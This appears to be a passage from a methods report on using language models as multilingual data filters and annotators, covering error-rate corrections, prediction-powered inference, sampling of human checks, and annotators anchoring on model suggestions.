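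In models with 1 billion parameters, this selection raised average accuracy from 38.5% to about 41%, about the same gain as with earlier filters that needed good example texts in each language. The gain was about 1 point with 3 billion parameters and half a point with 8 billion. The larger models had little chance to improve more, because Sabolčec and colleagues trained them on the selected text only in a short final stage. The largest had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the selected text added 63 billion.

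A version of the small model trained only on English scores did almost as well at selecting text in 21 languages, but it fell behind on a test of cultural knowledge. Educational value depends mostly on content, and the underlying multilingual model can recognise similar content in different languages. A filter can therefore work even if it cannot tell well-written Basque from badly written Basque.

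For smaller languages, Sabolčec and colleagues had fewer benchmarks and used weaker checks. In eight languages, including Basque, they compared the classifier's scores for ordinary web pages and for encyclopedia-style articles written by a Qwen model. The articles scored higher even when the classifier had not been trained on that language. Beyond the 100 languages, they checked only whether the classifier's scores rose and fell with grades from three model judges. The scores mostly did, with exceptions such as one judge's grades for Asháninka, a language of Peru.

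Neither check involved a speaker of the language. The classifier and the judges also applied much the same English definition of educational value, so they could agree and both be wrong about a page. The encyclopedia test rewards a classifier for preferring text that a model wrote, and a filter with that preference could let machine-translated pages through in the languages where they would do the most damage.

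## How to use a model as an annotator in many languages

Comparing languages with a model's labels requires more accuracy than filtering web pages, because a filter can make many mistakes and still improve the training data on average. If the model reads one language better than another, it makes different mistakes in each, and those mistakes can look like a difference between the languages.

Suppose that 20% of posts are hateful in each of two languages, and a model labels every post. In the first language, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. It correctly flags 19% of all posts and wrongly flags 4%, so it labels 23% as hateful. In the second language, its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity is 0.85. It correctly flags 15% of all posts and wrongly flags 12%, so it labels 27% as hateful. The second language appears to have 4 percentage points more hate speech only because the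 model is less accurate there. Labelling more posts wouldn't correct this error. With a million posts per language, the difference would be highly statistically significant even though the true rates are equal.

Errors can also hide a real difference. If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. At the second language's accuracy, that factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.

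*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares countries partly by classifying tweets. It warns that its rankings may reflect how well the classifier works in each language as well as real differences between countries. However, a review in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that studies using trained text classifiers almost never discussed or corrected the bias from wrong labels.

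### Correcting the count

If we know the model's error rates, we can work backwards from its count. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first language this gives (0.23 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.20, and in the second (0.27 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.20.

Each language needs its own error rates. Pooling the checked posts and using the average rates (0.85 and 0.90) would give 17% for the first language and 23% for the second, a wider false gap than before the correction. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data. Experts had labelled news articles and party manifestos from nine languages with 19 values, such as security and achievement. A trained classifier then labelled 14,569 of the sentences in English translation. Its raw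 counts made differences between languages too small, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates made the differences 1.6 to 2 times too large. Separate rates for each language removed most of that bias, but the estimates became so noisy that they detected only 10% of the clear differences.

The noise comes from the small number of checked texts. If native speakers check 200 random posts in the second language, only about 40 will be hateful, so a sensitivity estimate of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 13 points. After the correction, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. If the researcher had ignored the model and counted the hateful posts among the 200, the margin would have been 5.5 points.

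Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. Their result implies that, if a model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction doesn't help at any prevalence unless both are above about 0.85. When 20% of texts are positive, both must be above about 0.89. They estimated these rates for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

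The formula breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns. If both are 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. The formula also fails for very rare categories. If one post in a thousand is hateful, a model with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly flags about ten harmless posts for every hateful post in the data.

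### Which texts to check

Checking more of the posts that the model flagged doesn't measure sensitivity any better, even though it finds more hateful posts. If speakers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts in the second language, they will find about 62 hateful ones instead of 40. But sensitivity depends on how many hateful posts the model missed, and those are all among the unflagged ones.

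It is more useful to check posts the model was unsure about. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, grouped the reports by the probability the model gave them. The researchers checked many reports from the middle, where the model was unsure, and a random selection from each end. They applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, 78% of which were true cases, because true cases were too rare in the full collection.

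The table shows the same idea applied to 200 posts in the second language, assuming the model was unsure about most of the posts it missed.

| Posts | Share of the collection | Hateful | Checked | Hateful posts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27% | 56% | 60 | 33 |
| Unflagged, model unsure | 13% | 31% | 80 | 25 |
| Unflagged, model confident | 60% | 2% | 60 | 1 |

The model flagged 33 of the 59 hateful posts in this sample, which looks like a sensitivity of 56%. That figure is too low because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of doubtful posts than the collection does. Weighting each checked post by the share of the collection it represents corrects for this. That share is 0.45% for a flagged post (27% divided by 60), 0.16% for a post from the second group and 1% for one from the third. The weighted sensitivity is 75%, with a margin of error of about 10 points instead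 of 13.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. It starts with the model's count and adds its average error on the texts that people checked:

estimate = model's share over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over checked texts

In the second language the model flags 27% of all posts. In a random sample of 200 posts, speakers label 40 as hateful and the model labels 54. The model's rate is therefore 7 points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 27% gives an estimate of 20%. This correction removes the model's bias from the estimate, and using model labels for all the posts reduces the noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels less weight when they correlate less with the human labels.

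*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of each method. The table applies them to the two languages, with 200 randomly selected, checked posts and a very large number of model labels in each.

| Method | Margin of error, first language | Margin of error, second language |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
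| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points | 4.7 points |

In the first language, every method clearly improves on human labels alone. In the second, only PPI++ improves on them, and by less than a point.

Prediction-powered inference needs checked texts that represent the collection, either because the researcher chose them at random or used weights like those above. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the checked texts come from a source with a different share of positives. If half of the checked posts in the second language were hateful, the estimate would be 32%, while the older correction would still give 20% as long as the model's error rates stayed the same. The older correction is therefore better for reusing an old set of checked texts, though error rates measured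 on news stories may not hold for tweets.

Yeste and Rosso also tested prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each language. It detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for raw counts and 74% for the human labels alone. About 20 annotated documents per language, or roughly 600 sentences, were enough to beat raw counts on the clear differences. With about six documents per language, it did worse than raw counts.

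These corrections can make an analysis miss real effects. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the expected rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points, so a corrected comparison will often be inconclusive. Using 100 human labels alone produced false findings at a rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for a mixture of human and uncorrected model labels.

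### A procedure

The first question is whether the label concerns the meaning of a text or the quality of its language. Models do best on labels that need only the gist of a text, such as its topic. The evidence that they can grade fluency or naturalness in low-resource languages is much weaker, so a project that needs such grades should plan for people to do most of the grading.

The next step is to draw a sample in every language from the texts the project will analyse. Translations of an English sample are a poor substitute, because they may be easier for a model to label than text that speakers write themselves. The 2026 survey of multilingual model judges advises researchers to record who the human annotators are, including how well they know the language and the subject. Dialect matters too, since people may misjudge text in a dialect they don't know.

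At least two speakers should then label the same texts independently, because their agreement shows how well a model could be expected to do. The teams in different languages also need to apply the categories the same way. In the data that Yeste and Rosso used, each language had its own team, and the teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences and 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of that gap may come from the teams rather than the texts, and prediction-powered inference would reproduce that part because the method treats the human labels as correct.

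In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had the same problem at the language-learning company Duolingo. They wrote more detailed guidelines for labelling what a sentence reveals about its speaker (for example, that someone who says "my wife is smart" is an adult) and had annotators relabel the sentences most likely to be disputed. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) and hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1), because annotators had been inferring gender in different ways. Bilingual annotators who label texts in two of the languages can reveal such differences before they are reported as findings.

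The researcher can use the human labels to compare different setups. The options worth testing are instructions in English and in the language of the texts, translating the texts into English first, and models from at least two developers. Translation has helped some models slightly and hurt others, and naming the language or adding a cue in it has brought only small gains, so the effects are hard to predict. The best model can also change with the language. In work by Cruz Blandón and colleagues that the survey describes, GPT-4o was the best judge in English, but a Qwen model was slightly ahead of it in German, Spanish and French. A Llama model was far behind in those three languages but did well in Hindi.

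These comparisons should use only part of the human sample. The option that scores best on a set of texts does so partly by luck, so its error rates have to be measured on texts that weren't used to choose it. The researcher should also fix the model and prompt before looking at any difference between languages. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among their models and a few reworded prompts, someone could get a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. Careful researchers can also be misled, because even the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

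The report should give separate results for each language, because an average over 20 languages can look good even when the model is useless in three of them. These results should include how many texts people checked, how well they agreed, the model's sensitivity and specificity, and the corrected share with its margin of error.

The last step is to set a threshold below which people do the labelling, and it depends on what the labels are for. If each label decides something, such as whether to remove a post, the model should agree with a speaker about as often as a second speaker does. For counts, the formulas behind PPI++ allow a more exact rule. When model labels are plentiful, a number of randomly checked texts is worth

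checked texts / (1 − r²)

human labels, where r is the Matthews correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the first language r is about 0.86, so 200 checked posts are worth about 750. In the second it is 0.54, and they are worth about 280. At 0.3 they would be worth 220. A reasonable threshold is around 0.5, where the model adds a third to the value of the human labels. Below that, paying speakers to label more texts is usually simpler and safer. The right threshold also depends on how much each human label costs, and a language close to it needs more checked texts, because 200 don't measure r very precisely.

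### Keeping the model's labels out of sight

All of this depends on human labels that the model has not influenced. Annotators who review a model's labels are prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, choosing among 20 themes. Some saw only the quotes, and others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

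When annotators worked unaided, the majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. If the assisted labels are treated as correct, GPT-4's F1 rises from 0.47 to 0.79. Assisted annotators also found 19 quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data, while unaided ones found only four. The suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save them time, though having to rate how helpful the suggestions were may have slowed them down.

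These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts might be better at resisting the suggestions. But *The LLM Effect* (2024) describes annotators who questioned a model's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

Anchoring especially harms the corrections above. If speakers accept whatever the model suggests, the average difference between human and model labels is close to zero, and prediction-powered inference returns roughly the model's own 27%. Agreement between the annotators also rises because they have all seen the same suggestions, which makes the human labels look more reliable than they are.

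Researchers still check a judge's labels by showing them to annotators. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), annotators in seven languages, including Igbo and Yoruba, saw the category a judge had given each failed answer and said whether it was right. They confirmed 104 of 117 clear cases, or 89%. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) has a better design for a similar question. Speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam each labelled 50 mathematics answers themselves, using the same instructions as the judge, and the researchers then compared their labels with the judge's.

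A model's labels can still help catch careless mistakes after people have recorded their own. At Duolingo, annotators labelled first, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the sentences where the model disagreed with them. But when reviewers look only at disagreements, every change they make moves the human labels closer to the model's, so the model's errors should be measured against the annotators' original labels.

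### When there are too few speakers

In some languages, a project may not find two qualified annotators who have time. Before giving up, it can look beyond the usual crowdworking platforms. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that reached speakers of under-served languages through existing community groups and joint hackathons. The organisers built a simple annotation tool and had to work out how to keep participants engaged and give them credit.

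If speakers can label only a few dozen texts, better statistics help a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true share of texts with a given label together with the judge's error rates, and allows only error rates that are plausible given the checked texts. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when it also grouped texts by the judge's confidence.

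Borrowing error rates from other languages is riskier. Yeste and Rosso left out each language in turn and corrected its differences from the others with a factor learned from the remaining eight. The corrected differences were almost exactly the right size on average, but for individual languages they ranged from about half the right size for French to one and a half times for Hebrew.

A single speaker can still support a limited claim by checking only texts that the model flagged. Suppose the model flags 27% of posts, and the speaker reads 50 of them and finds 28 hateful. Then the hateful posts among those flagged make up about 15% of the collection, with a range of 11% to 19%. If the speaker's judgement is sound, the true share of hate speech is at least that high, because the model may have missed some. This supports the claim that hate speech is common in the language, but not a ranking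 against another language, because the number of missed posts is unknown and may differ between the two.

If no speaker is available, the researcher can only report the model's count and show how much the answer depends on guesses about the model's accuracy. If the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and its specificity anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, then for a count of 27% the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 49%. That range is often too wide to be useful, but publishing it is better than publishing 27%.

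Low counts need the most caution. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults it was meant to find. A near-zero count from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common the faults are, and no correction can fix it. If a model reports hardly any hate speech in Fon, a language in which models gain almost nothing from reading an article, there may be little hate speech in the collection, or the model may not recognise it.
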